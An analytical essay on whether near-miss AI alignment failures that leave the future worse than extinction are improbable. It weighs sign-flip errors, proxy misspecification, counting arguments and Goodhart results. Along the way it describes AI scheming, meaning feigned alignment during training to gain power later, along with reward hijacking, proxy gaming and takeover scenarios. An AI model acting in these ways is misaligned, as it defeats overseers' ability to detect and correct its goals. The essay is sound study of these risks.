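# Skeptical arguments that near-miss suffering outcomes are improbable

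## What a near miss is and what the skeptics deny

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines AI alignment as the work of making an AI system behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A near miss is an attempt at alignment that gives an AI goals close to the intended ones but wrong in some respect. Some writers fear that a near miss with a very powerful AI could leave the future worse than human extinction would, because the AI would care about minds, create them in enormous numbers and get something about them badly wrong. ("Care" in this literature means only that the AI's goal takes account of minds, not that the AI has feelings.) Skeptics answer that such outcomes are too improbable to matter.

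Most discussion of AI risk concerns a wide miss, in which the AI's goals have nothing to do with human values. In the stock example, an AI sets out to make as many paperclips as possible, and humanity dies because the AI uses the Earth for other purposes. Near misses fall between this and success, and they vary widely. An early draft on the forum LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, describes an AI that truly loves mankind, concludes after long reasoning that everyone should be put to sleep like an old dog, and makes a virus that keeps people blissful until they die. That near miss ends in extinction, but the dispute is over near misses with outcomes worse than extinction.

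The usual scale for ranking futures as higher or lower gives the value zero to a future with no sentient beings (beings that can feel). A worse-than-extinction outcome is any future below zero. A future's value depends mainly on welfare, meaning how well or badly sentient beings' lives go for them. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a very simple version in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0, so a future in which the unhappy outnumber the happy is worse than an empty one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), calls the risk of such a future "hyperexistential", but he uses a slightly different threshold. He counts futures that are worse than one in which an AI quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips.

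The better-known term s-risk, short for suffering risk, is broader. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, from any cause. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* includes sadistic dictators, wars between AIs and the lives of wild animals on other planets, none of which requires a near miss. An s-risk also doesn't have to be worse than extinction. Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) gives the example of an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Many moral views would rank that future as very good, but a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, might judge its overall value to be negative. People can therefore agree on the facts about a possible future but disagree about whether it belongs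 in this debate.

### Tomasik's two cases

In an undated essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives two examples, one of which he calls SignFlip. An AI contains a function V that scores every possible future and perfectly describes human values, and its designers tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray then flips the sign, so the AI maximizes −V instead. It now looks for the future with the lowest V, which is the worst one by human standards. The result is worse if the designers described human values more precisely.

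Tomasik calls this toy example "hopefully unrealistic" and says how engineers could prevent it. Error-correcting memory would prevent errors from cosmic rays. A programmer's misplaced minus sign worries him a little more, but sanity checks would help, as would having independent teams specify the function. But he points out that people do make such slips. In 2016 Charles Delavan, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, meant to warn a colleague that an email was "illegitimate" but typed that it was legitimate. The mistake let hackers into the account of the campaign's chairman, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

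In the other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates have something like mental illness, so severe that their lives are not worth living. Such an error could arise without a typing mistake, through a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want. Happiness is hard to measure, so designers might settle for reports of contentment, which a mind could give without being content.

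Tomasik expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower in MisconfiguredMinds than after a sign flip. A sign-flipped AI searches for whatever arrangement of matter holds the most suffering. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds is trying to produce something else, and the suffering is a by-product, so nothing drives it toward the maximum. Such an AI might also have learned enough about human values to avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, a restraint that a paperclip maker would lack. And many near misses could distort the concept of sentience so badly that the AI made few sentient beings. For these reasons Tomasik does not think it obvious that near misses hold more suffering overall than wide misses, or even than success. He thinks they might because of SignFlip and its more realistic relatives, which could be bad enough to matter a lot even at low odds.

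Not everyone finds the two cases convincing. In the comments on a forum post, *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk*, one reader recommends the essay and calls near misses potentially "an enormous concern", while another asks for a more realistic example because neither case seems reasonably likely to them. The request is fair, but it applies more to the literal sign flip, which is easy to dismiss because checking minus signs takes little effort. Those checks wouldn't prevent MisconfiguredMinds, where the AI pursues its goal without any malfunction and the fault lies in its idea of happiness.

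### Cruel creators and early lock-in

Gloor's essay widens the class of near misses to include cases where an AI's creators are unethical or incompetent. Progress in alignment makes it more likely that an AI will share whatever values its creators want to install. They might follow an ideology that is hateful toward some group, or hold a distorted kind of libertarianism and grant every living person, including a few sadists, an astronomical share of resources to use as they please.

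Gloor says only that an AI serving a cruel master could "loosely" count as a near miss. Such an AI has exactly the goals its makers intended, so arguments that alignment errors rarely produce goals close to human values do not apply to it. To show that this case is improbable, a skeptic would have to argue about who is likely to control the first very powerful systems and what they would want.

Gloor finds another danger "perhaps more plausible". Designers might fix a definition of happiness and suffering in an AI's goals too early, and the definition might leave out minds that people would come to care about after more reflection, such as simple digital minds comparable to insects. These could be animals in nature simulations run for their beauty, or characters in elaborate virtual-reality games. An AI with a random goal would be just as indifferent to them, but an AI that shares human values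 is more likely to create them, because people value sentient life and things that resemble it. In a newer version of this worry, from *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, an AI faithful to present-day society's values and practices could make their blind spots permanent.

A milder flaw might have a similar effect. Sotala and Gloor use the term "flawed realization" for an AI that gets human values mostly right but has one fault that drastically changes the outcome. For instance, a system that learned its values from the historical record might give too much weight to values that people have since abandoned. Some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought the "improper" dreams it might cause were worse than the pain.

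Gloor's essay also covers threats that rival AIs might make against an aligned AI, where the harm comes from a rival even though the aligned AI's goals contain no mistake.

### Why an almost aligned AI would create minds

All of these cases depend on the difference between terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. An AI built to make paperclips has no terminal interest in minds. It might create some as workers or in simulations, and Gloor thinks an AI indifferent to suffering would do so for even a slight benefit, but it would have no reason to create more than its paperclip production required. An AI that places terminal value on happy lives has a reason to create as many as it can. That goal would make a very good future possible, but a slightly garbled version of it would lead the AI to fill the universe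 with minds whose lives go badly.

DiGiovanni argues that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures will not produce an AI that tries to increase it. Training that almost succeeds, however, makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, and an error can then lead the AI to increase suffering instead of preventing it. OpenAI encountered a harmless example of this kind of reversal when a bug made a language model maximize the outputs that people rated worst. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI that maximizes V is right next to one that maximizes −V in the space of possible designs. He proposes keeping a full description of human values out of early systems, especially the part about fates worse than death, so that no simple error could select such a fate.

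The designers' choice of values also matters. Tomasik notes that a negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimize suffering, would never ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, so they would not risk MisconfiguredMinds. Their AI would still be fully exposed to a sign flip.

If this reasoning is right, the danger from near misses need not fall steadily as alignment improves. Tomasik pictures it rising and then falling. With no alignment research, the result is something like a paperclip maker and the near-miss risk is about zero. The risk peaks at some intermediate level of research and returns to zero if the research is perfect, so whether a little more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak the field is on. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early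 alignment group, was already asking how "worse-than-paperclipping" AIs are distributed around friendly ones in the space of possible minds. He expected to learn this by trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

### Four meanings of "improbable"

People who call these outcomes improbable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

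They may mean that a worse-than-extinction near miss is less likely than extinction. Many people who take the danger seriously accept this. DiGiovanni, whose guide argues for work on s-risks, writes that the worst of them seem "much less likely" than human extinction, and Yudkowsky calls hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target". Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but they count s-risks from every cause, so their claim doesn't show how likely near misses are. An outcome can also be less likely than extinction without being very unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. An outcome a hundred times less likely than a 10% risk still has a one in a thousand chance of happening.

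A different claim is that such outcomes are rare among alignment failures. Skeptics can cite Gloor himself, who thinks that the "vast majority" of flawed outcomes contain no more suffering than an ordinary wide miss would. The familiar argument for expecting extinction from AI also supports this claim. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay that disputes the argument, summarizes it as the claim that most of the goals an AI might end up with are incompatible with human survival. But human extinction would not rule out MisconfiguredMinds, since an AI could create new minds without keeping any existing people alive.

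Others ask how likely a terrible future is if people do survive. Forethought's *Better Futures* separately estimates the chance of surviving this century and how good the future will be if we do. Its author thinks survival is more than 80% likely and expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than a tenth of the value it could. That estimate is pessimistic but still above zero, and a disappointing future is different from one worse than extinction.

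A bad future can be unlikely overall and still be likely if people survive. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 30% chance of succeeding, a 69% chance of failing and killing everyone, and a 1% chance of failing but leaving people alive in a future worse than extinction. That bad future makes up about 1.4% of the failures and 3% of the cases in which people survive. Now suppose the chance of success is only 1% and the chance of extinction is 98%. The bad future still has a 1% chance and makes up about 1% of the failures, but it is now half of the cases in which people survive. A skeptic who is optimistic about alignment and one who expects extinction can therefore agree that the bad future is unlikely, yet disagree widely about how likely it is if people survive.

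The skeptics' last claim is that the probability is too low to affect anyone's decisions. Sotala and Gloor accept the principle that if s-risks seemed "exceedingly unlikely", there would be little reason to care about them. How low the probability must be depends on how bad the outcome is. Tomasik offers a deliberately crude calculation. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI values that oppose suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while a sign flip would produce the full amount. If the chance of a sign flip is above one in a million, those values do more harm than good in expectation. The threshold is higher for milder outcomes. If MisconfiguredMinds held a thousandth of the possible suffering, its chance would have to exceed one in a thousand before it outweighed the benefit. Yudkowsky gives no figures,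 but he wants designers to avoid "even very tiny probabilities" of hyperexistential outcomes. He agrees with the skeptics that the target is small, but still thinks it should influence how people build AI.

Skeptics give four main reasons for thinking these outcomes are improbable. First, very few of the goals an AI could end up with would lead it to create suffering on a large scale, so an error will nearly always produce a different goal. Second, an AI that valued welfare and understood minds well would notice if the creatures it meant to make happy were miserable, and would correct the mistake. Third, an AI with other goals would have no use for suffering, and producing it would take resources away from those goals. Fourth, the people most worried about these outcomes tend to hold moral views on which such outcomes would be exceptionally bad, so they may give unlikely failures more weight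 than the evidence supports.

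## How large is the region of near-miss goals?

Yudkowsky gives the standard version of the small-target argument, the skeptics' claim that very few goals lead to large-scale suffering. Most simple goals, he writes, imply rearranging the universe in a way that "merely kills us". An AI's goal would have to favor, or at least single out, a particular region of terrible outcomes to produce something worse, and hardly any goals do.

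Yudkowsky qualifies this ("or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so"), and he argues for reducing the small chance anyway by contrasting it with ordinary extinction. An AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if its internal limits failed, so engineers can only try to prevent that failure. Similarly, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34 is a small design change away from one that gets −34, and nobody worries about it. Fates worse than death take up much less of the space of possible designs, so designers can stay well away from them. For example, the people who label examples for an early system could give every outcome that is "dead or worse" the same label, which would give the system less information for telling those outcomes apart. An error would then need further bad luck to reach the worse outcomes.

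The small-target argument applies better to SignFlip than to MisconfiguredMinds, because in MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is a by-product and the AI never aims for a terrible outcome. The relevant region for MisconfiguredMinds contains the goals that require enormous numbers of minds and misdescribe what makes their lives go well. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate that region's size.

The region of goals that would count as success is also small. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering describes human values as an extremely narrow subset of all possible values. If a tiny share of the space meant a negligible probability, a good future would be negligibly likely too, and nobody who works on alignment believes that. People are trying to give AI human values, which makes both success and a near miss likelier than the size of their regions suggests.

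### The dartboard

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared the problem to throwing a dart. The bullseye is worth a great many points, but some other areas of the board have very negative scores, because an AI with a goal vaguely like the one its programmers intended could cause suffering on a huge scale. A dart that misses the board altogether represents an AI with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, and scores zero. Minds that suffer are a rather specific arrangement of matter, and Byrnes thinks an AI with a random goal would almost certainly produce no such minds, except possibly its own.

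Byrnes agrees with the skeptics up to this point. But he also thinks that developers will hit the board by default, and would even if nobody had ever worked on AI safety. Every developer wants an AI to do what they intend, and anyone would try the obvious techniques. He expects those techniques to be good enough to rule out a totally random goal, but not to reach the bullseye. In that case, the size of the wall around the board doesn't affect the odds. He concludes that better aim is good because it brings the dart closer to the center.

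He says this about the kind of AI he works on and considers most likely. With other designs, he says, training might produce a system that hides an unrelated goal, such as wanting its field of view to be all white, even after reasonable efforts to prevent it. That would be a dart hitting the wall. The person he was answering also doubted that better aim always helps. If moving from the wall to the edge of the board makes things worse, it isn't obvious at what point moving further in starts to make them better.

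### Volume in many dimensions

A made-up example shows how little we can infer from a region's size about the chance of landing there. Suppose 100 numbers fully describe an AI's goal, so every possible goal is a point in a 100-dimensional space. The acceptable goals form a ball of radius 1, the target. Near misses form a thin shell around it, extending to radius 1.1. The whole space is a ball of radius 2 with the same center.

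In 100 dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the hundredth power of its radius, so the target and the shell together fill (1.1/2)^100 of the space, or about 10^−26. A skeptic could argue from this figure that a random goal has almost no chance of being a near miss.

But the shell is about 13,800 times as large as the target (1.1^100 − 1). On a flat dartboard, a ring of the same relative width would have only about a fifth of the bullseye's area. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Someone who knew only that a goal had landed in the target or the shell, and treated every point as equally likely, would be almost certain it was a near miss. The same geometry can therefore be used to argue that near misses are almost impossible or that they are almost inevitable.

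Training does not pick points evenly, however. Suppose instead that developers aim at the center and miss by a random amount in each dimension, following a normal distribution. The results then depend on the typical size of the error (its standard deviation):

| Typical error in each dimension | Lands in the target | Lands in the shell | Lands outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost never |
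| 0.105 | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| 0.15 | almost never | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The volumes are the same in every row, yet the chance of a near miss rises from almost zero to a half and then falls back. Tomasik expects this rise and fall as alignment research progresses. The dangerous range of errors is narrow, since 0.15 is less than twice 0.08, but this is because the shell was made thin, which limits the comfort a skeptic might take from it. If near misses extended out to radius 1.5, they would be common over a much wider range of errors.

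Nobody knows how to measure the distance between two real goals, but the example does show that a claim about probability requires a claim about how training selects goals.

### The dispute over counting arguments

AI researchers have had a closely related dispute about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can gain power and pursue its own. In a report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith described what he calls a counting argument. An AI with almost any long-term goal could scheme and do well in training, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

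Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. By the same reasoning, a neural network should always overfit, memorizing its training examples and failing on everything else. Their example is a network trained on 992 solved four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and the network learned to add even though virtually all of those functions give wrong answers to most other problems.

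Networks that fail on new cases are also fairly easy to find. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to match the training examples but fail on new ones. Many of these lay close to the good network that ordinary training found. The good network got 98.5% of new cases right, while the bad ones near it got less than 53% right on a task where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training still reached the small region of good solutions among many bad ones.

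Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because people make them to be fair, but not for training, which strongly favors some networks over others.

Their essay is about scheming, but its criticism also applies to arguments about near misses. We can't infer that near misses are likely from the fact that there are 13,800 times as many of them as good goals, because that treats every goal as equally likely. For the same reason, a skeptic can't infer that they are negligible from the fact that they fill 10^−26 of the space.

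It is unclear what "equally likely" would mean for goals. A 2026 forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if a random point is chosen along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random from the whole disk. Questions about a "random goal" likewise have no answer until someone says how the goal is chosen.

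One commenter on the post objects that the choice hardly matters, because almost any probability distribution over possible goals will give friendly ones a tiny share unless it builds in a lot of specific information about people. The post's author answers with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because evolution selected for legs. The author admits that nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that favors AIs that don't kill us.

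In the commenter's own example, the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly depends heavily on how it is selected. Using invented numbers, they put the chance at 1 in 10^9999 for a random network, perhaps 20% for one that developers build from a pretrained model, and perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter defends counting arguments, but still thinks that nearly all the work is in figuring out what training does.

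### Weighing goals by simplicity

Some defenders of counting arguments weigh goals by simplicity instead of counting them equally. Carlsmith warns that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague", but one precise version measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, calls counting and simplicity two aspects of the same thing. A short description leaves spare bits that can take any value, so a simple function corresponds to more programs than a complicated one. Counting programs this way gives a simple rule like addition a large share of the total, so the counting argument no longer predicts that networks will overfit.

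Code length supports Yudkowsky's claim about simple goals, since a complete description of human values would be very long. But it also counts against the claim that a sign flip is uniquely improbable. Once a program contains a function V that describes human values, writing −V takes about one more symbol. Before training, a measure based on code length therefore gives perfect success and its exact opposite roughly the same probability, which is far lower than the probability of extinction.

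An AI that openly minimized V instead of maximizing it would do terribly on its training tasks, and training would push it away from that goal. This gives skeptics a much better reason to dismiss the sign flip than the size of the target does, although this reason wouldn't apply if the error were in the training signal itself or happened after training ended.

Training offers less protection against MisconfiguredMinds. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness could behave correctly on every example its developers thought to include. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a similar case, a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to go right instead of to find the coin, because both goals had earned the same reward. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of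 the training games fixed the problem. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what a coin was and could see whether the AI had collected it. Designers who asked an AI to create new kinds of happy minds might find the result harder to check.

Byrnes also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do well in training whatever its goal was, because giving the right answers would be the best way to survive and pursue that goal later. Good performance would then be almost no evidence of what that goal was. He says the AI in the coin game was far from capable of this, and he isn't sure it's a good way to think about current language models. If it did happen, the most likely result would be a wide miss, since nothing would have tied the AI's goal to human values.

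### What share of near misses is worse than extinction?

Even if training often produced near-miss goals, most of those goals might lead to no more suffering than a typical wide miss. The skeptics' best support for this claim is *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, where Gloor concedes that the vast majority of flawed outcomes probably contain no more suffering than that.

That concession supports the skeptics only if they also accept Byrnes's picture of a wide miss. On his dartboard, a wide miss scores zero, so an outcome with no more suffering than a wide miss would not score below zero either. Gloor, however, expects an AI with unrelated goals to fill space with so much activity that large amounts of both happiness and suffering would arise along the way. On his view, a near miss could be no worse than a typical wide miss and still be worse than extinction.

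Gloor gives rough odds for futures in which Earth-originating civilization or its machines spread through space, whatever the cause. He thinks a nearly ideal future is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness. But he considers futures made up almost entirely of suffering "very rare", because most bad futures would contain some happiness. These estimates put most of the probability in a broad middle, where people with different moral views would disagree about which futures are bad overall. He also suggests that failed attempts at utopia may produce dystopias more often than random goals do, but he leaves this for future research and gives no estimate.

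*Pessimistic Shard Theory*, a forum post about how AI systems acquire values, is more pessimistic. It argues briefly that if humans are still around, most of the things an AI could do to them are bad. Like other counting arguments, this assumes a random choice among the possibilities, but an AI that kept people alive because it partly shared their values would not choose at random what to do to them. An outcome can also be bad and still be much better than extinction.

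The same post explains why people usually don't worry about partial alignment. They think that even a partial solution is a long way off, and that the lessons from finding one would quickly lead researchers to a full solution. In the geometric example, the typical error would shrink from 0.15 to 0.08 so fast that the field would spend little time in between. This may be the most practical of the skeptics' arguments about near misses, because it concerns how research progresses rather than how many goals there are. However, a single very powerful AI built during that time could be enough to cause a near miss.

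Suppose 1% of the shell in this example were worse than extinction. That part would still have 138 times the volume of the target. But if the bad goals were scattered evenly through the shell and developers aimed with a typical error of 0.105, developers would hit a bad goal about 0.5% of the time and the target 26% of the time. The actual share of bad goals depends on what a powerful AI would do with a slightly wrong goal, which we can't work out from geometry.

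### The deep pit around the peak

Two commenters on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* approached the question by asking what the future would probably be like if humanity survived.

The pessimist of the pair expected that if people didn't go extinct, a single AI would control the future and a near miss at alignment would have caused large amounts of suffering. The pessimist thought of alignment as a peak with a "deep pit" around it. Human values have many parts, and an AI that missed only one or two might keep people alive but make their lives bad.

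The other commenter, a skeptic, thought failed alignment would typically take one of two forms. In the first, the AI exploits a proxy, for instance by switching on its own reward signal instead of doing what people ask. This would usually produce a universe without people, because "person" is a complicated concept and the proxy wouldn't be reliably tied to it. In the second, a hidden optimizer arises inside the system and takes over with completely alien goals, and again no people survive. This argument is stronger than the one from volume because it concerns how alignment fails. The pessimist replied that both cases end in extinction, so they don't show what to expect if people survive.

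The skeptic then appealed to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. People certainly survive if the AI is aligned and almost certainly don't if it is misaligned. So unless alignment is very unlikely to begin with, their survival is strong evidence that the AI is aligned.

The conclusion depends on how likely alignment is to succeed and how likely people are to survive a misaligned AI, and the commenters gave neither number. If alignment has a 30% chance of succeeding and people have a 1% chance of surviving a misaligned AI, then out of 1,000 possible futures, 300 have an aligned AI and everyone survives. The other 700 have a misaligned AI, and people survive in 7 of them. The AI is therefore misaligned in 7 of the 307 futures with survivors, or about 2%. If alignment instead has a 1% chance of succeeding and people have a 10% chance of surviving a misaligned AI,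 then 10 futures have an aligned AI and 990 have a misaligned one, with survivors in 99 of those. The AI is then misaligned in 99 of the 109 futures with survivors, or about 91%.

If *a* is the chance of alignment and *s* is the chance of surviving a misaligned AI, the misaligned share of surviving futures is (1 − *a*)*s* / [(1 − *a*)*s* + *a*]. This share exceeds one half when *s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is about 43% if the chance of alignment is 30%, and about 1% if the chance of alignment is 1%. The pessimist correctly identified the main disagreement. They thought that full alignment was extremely unlikely and that many partial failures could leave people alive.

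The skeptic's assumption that a misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone is also open to dispute. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AIs at only about 25%, although it expects around half of the people now living to die. If people survived every kind of misaligned AI 75% of the time, the calculation would look very different:

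| Chance of alignment | 1% survive a misaligned AI | 10% survive | 75% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The percentages in the table are the share of surviving futures in which the AI is misaligned, which is different from the share in which life is worse than extinction. Redwood Research thinks people might survive because even an AI misaligned enough to seize power could care a little about keeping them alive. Such an AI might take nearly everything in the universe and leave people with comfortable lives on Earth. Many people would consider that future a terrible waste, but it would not be worse than extinction if nothing else in it suffered.

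To estimate how many futures are worse than extinction, the commenters would also have needed to estimate what share of the misaligned futures with survivors are that bad. Misaligned futures make up 91% of all futures with survivors. If 1% of these misaligned futures were worse than extinction, they would make up about 0.9% of all futures with survivors and 0.1% of all 1,000 futures, including those in which everyone dies. If half were worse than extinction, the shares would be about 45% and 5%. The skeptic could therefore be right that the worst futures are improbable even if most futures with survivors are misaligned.

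The calculation also leaves out futures that contain minds but no people. A commenter on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* guesses that an AI probably wouldn't create beings whose welfare matters morally unless its makers were aiming for them or trained it in a way that closely resembled evolution. This is reassuring about wide misses but not about MisconfiguredMinds, where the makers are aiming for such beings.

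## Does optimizing a slightly wrong goal end below zero?

Even if training did produce a near-miss goal, skeptics can argue that pursuing it would seldom lead to a future worse than an empty one. They have two incompatible arguments for this. One is that human value is fragile, so a small error would leave the future with almost no value, and the other is that it is robust enough for the future to still be good despite the error.

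### Fragile value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that any future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He argued that human values have many parts and that losing any one of several could ruin everything. Carlsmith goes through Yudkowsky's examples. An AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. One that ignored contact with reality might put everyone into machines that give them pleasant illusions. One that ignored consciousness might build a thriving civilization in which nobody feels anything.

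None of these futures is below zero. A short summary of the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, describes the result of leaving out one value as "dull, flat, pointless, or empty". Some people, including friends of Carlsmith's, would even call the first two futures good. He also passes on the researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. The examples don't show that every small change would lose so much value.

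The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. A slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one in ordinary situations, but a very powerful AI searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the two no longer agree. The highest score on the wrong goal is then no guide to the score on the right one, so we should expect the outcome to have only the average value of a random arrangement of matter, which contains nobody.

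Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight. He points out that people's values differ slightly too, so the same reasoning would suggest that each person's ideal future is worthless to everyone else. But he thinks many people, given that much power, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

A more specific problem for near misses is which set of outcomes to average over. An AI whose goal calls for minds will choose among arrangements of matter that are full of minds, rather than settle on a random arrangement, and the average value of those it chooses among may be far from zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, likewise distinguishes the possible uses of resources, nearly all of which probably have zero value, from the likely ones, and notes that a use of resources can also have negative value.

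### Robust value

The optimistic argument starts from the premise that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. People put up with factory farms because they like cheap meat, and few would insist on keeping the farms if they could get the same meat without them. An AI with roughly human values would therefore count suffering as at least somewhat bad, and with very advanced technology it would rarely need to accept any. Its mistakes would mostly waste opportunities. If it aimed at happiness and sometimes produced misery by accident, we should still expect more happiness than misery.

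This seems right for goals that an AI can satisfy. Abundance doesn't help if the goal has no limit, because an AI that maximizes the number of minds can always make more by giving each one fewer resources, however many resources it has. The argument also depends on the AI being able to tell happiness from misery, which it can't do in MisconfiguredMinds, at least until it notices its mistake.

Some cases fit neither version. A reader commenting in *What is human morals and metamorals?* describes the Kzinti, aliens from science fiction. Their best possible world has hierarchies, duels to the death and females who are less than fully sentient, but also exploration and technology. Such a world would keep much of what people care about. Whether its overall value was above zero would depend on how life went for those at the bottom.

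Even if most errors leave a good world, the bad exceptions might be much larger than the good cases. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a hellish society seems about ten times as bad if it is ten times as big, but a wonderful one doesn't seem ten times as good. If a happy civilization of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible future, then using all of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach to produce as much badness as possible would give a result more than 10^22 times as far below zero as that civilization is above it. The essay treats this as a problem for the idea that goodness has a low upper limit, an idea it doesn't find promising anyway. A future that bad would also need an AI aiming for it, as in SignFlip.

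### What the Goodhart results assume

Several mathematical papers analyze strong optimization of an imperfect proxy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value of an option and ξ is the error. Optimizing means keeping only the options with the highest M, such as the top 1% and then the top 0.1%. They study how this changes the average G of the remaining options.

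The answer depends largely on the "tails" of G and ξ, meaning how often each takes extreme values. If huge errors are much more common than hugely good options, an option with an enormous M probably owes it to the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. Here are five of the cases in the two papers:

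| True value G | Error ξ | Average G under ever stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Large errors become rare quickly | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Heavy tail | Rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Bell curve | Bell curve, independent of G | Keeps rising |
| Zero or more | Heavy tail, with large errors mostly where G is small | Falls to zero |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail where G is worst | Falls without limit |

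In the second case, the optimizer does no better than random choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the fourth case "strong" Goodhart, which they define as true value going to its minimum. That minimum is zero because they chose a G that cannot be negative.

Only the last case is certain to end below extinction, because a quantity that falls without limit eventually passes any baseline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have therefore proved that optimizing an imperfect proxy can end worse than extinction. But they built the case to find out how bad things could get, and their result depends on the assumptions that true value can be arbitrarily bad and that extreme errors are most common among the worst options.

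The first assumption isn't enough without the second. A bell curve also has no lower limit, yet true value keeps rising in the third case. When G and ξ both follow bell curves centered on zero, the options with a proxy score of *m* have an average true value of *m* times a constant. That constant is negative only if the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated, and designers who tested such a proxy on ordinary cases would probably notice. For a proxy to look good at first and lead to something terrible later, its relationship to true value has to change at the extremes.

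Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that we should expect harmful over-optimization by default from very general AI systems. Human preferences are complicated, so the error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy omits. They add that nobody can check how heavy the error's tail is, because that would require writing down the true goal. They think true value could even fall without bound, though they acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Their argument gives a reason to expect large errors, but it doesn't show that the largest errors go with the worst outcomes, so a skeptic can accept it and still expect an empty universe.

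### Far below the best is not below zero

Papers in this field often use words like "catastrophic" for outcomes that are only much worse than they could have been. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlates at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version that scores highest on the designers' measure has a true score of 986, while the best available true score is 56,539. That is a loss of over 98%, but the true score could not have fallen below zero because it is a sum of positive numbers.

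In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define catastrophe with two reference points. The higher one is roughly the value of the world today, because an untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, leaving things as they were. The lower one is the value of the world after a superintelligent robot has maximized something arbitrary, such as a random function of its camera images. They take this to be close to zero, and assume for simplicity that it isn't negative on average. Their "catastrophe" is a fall below a threshold between the two.

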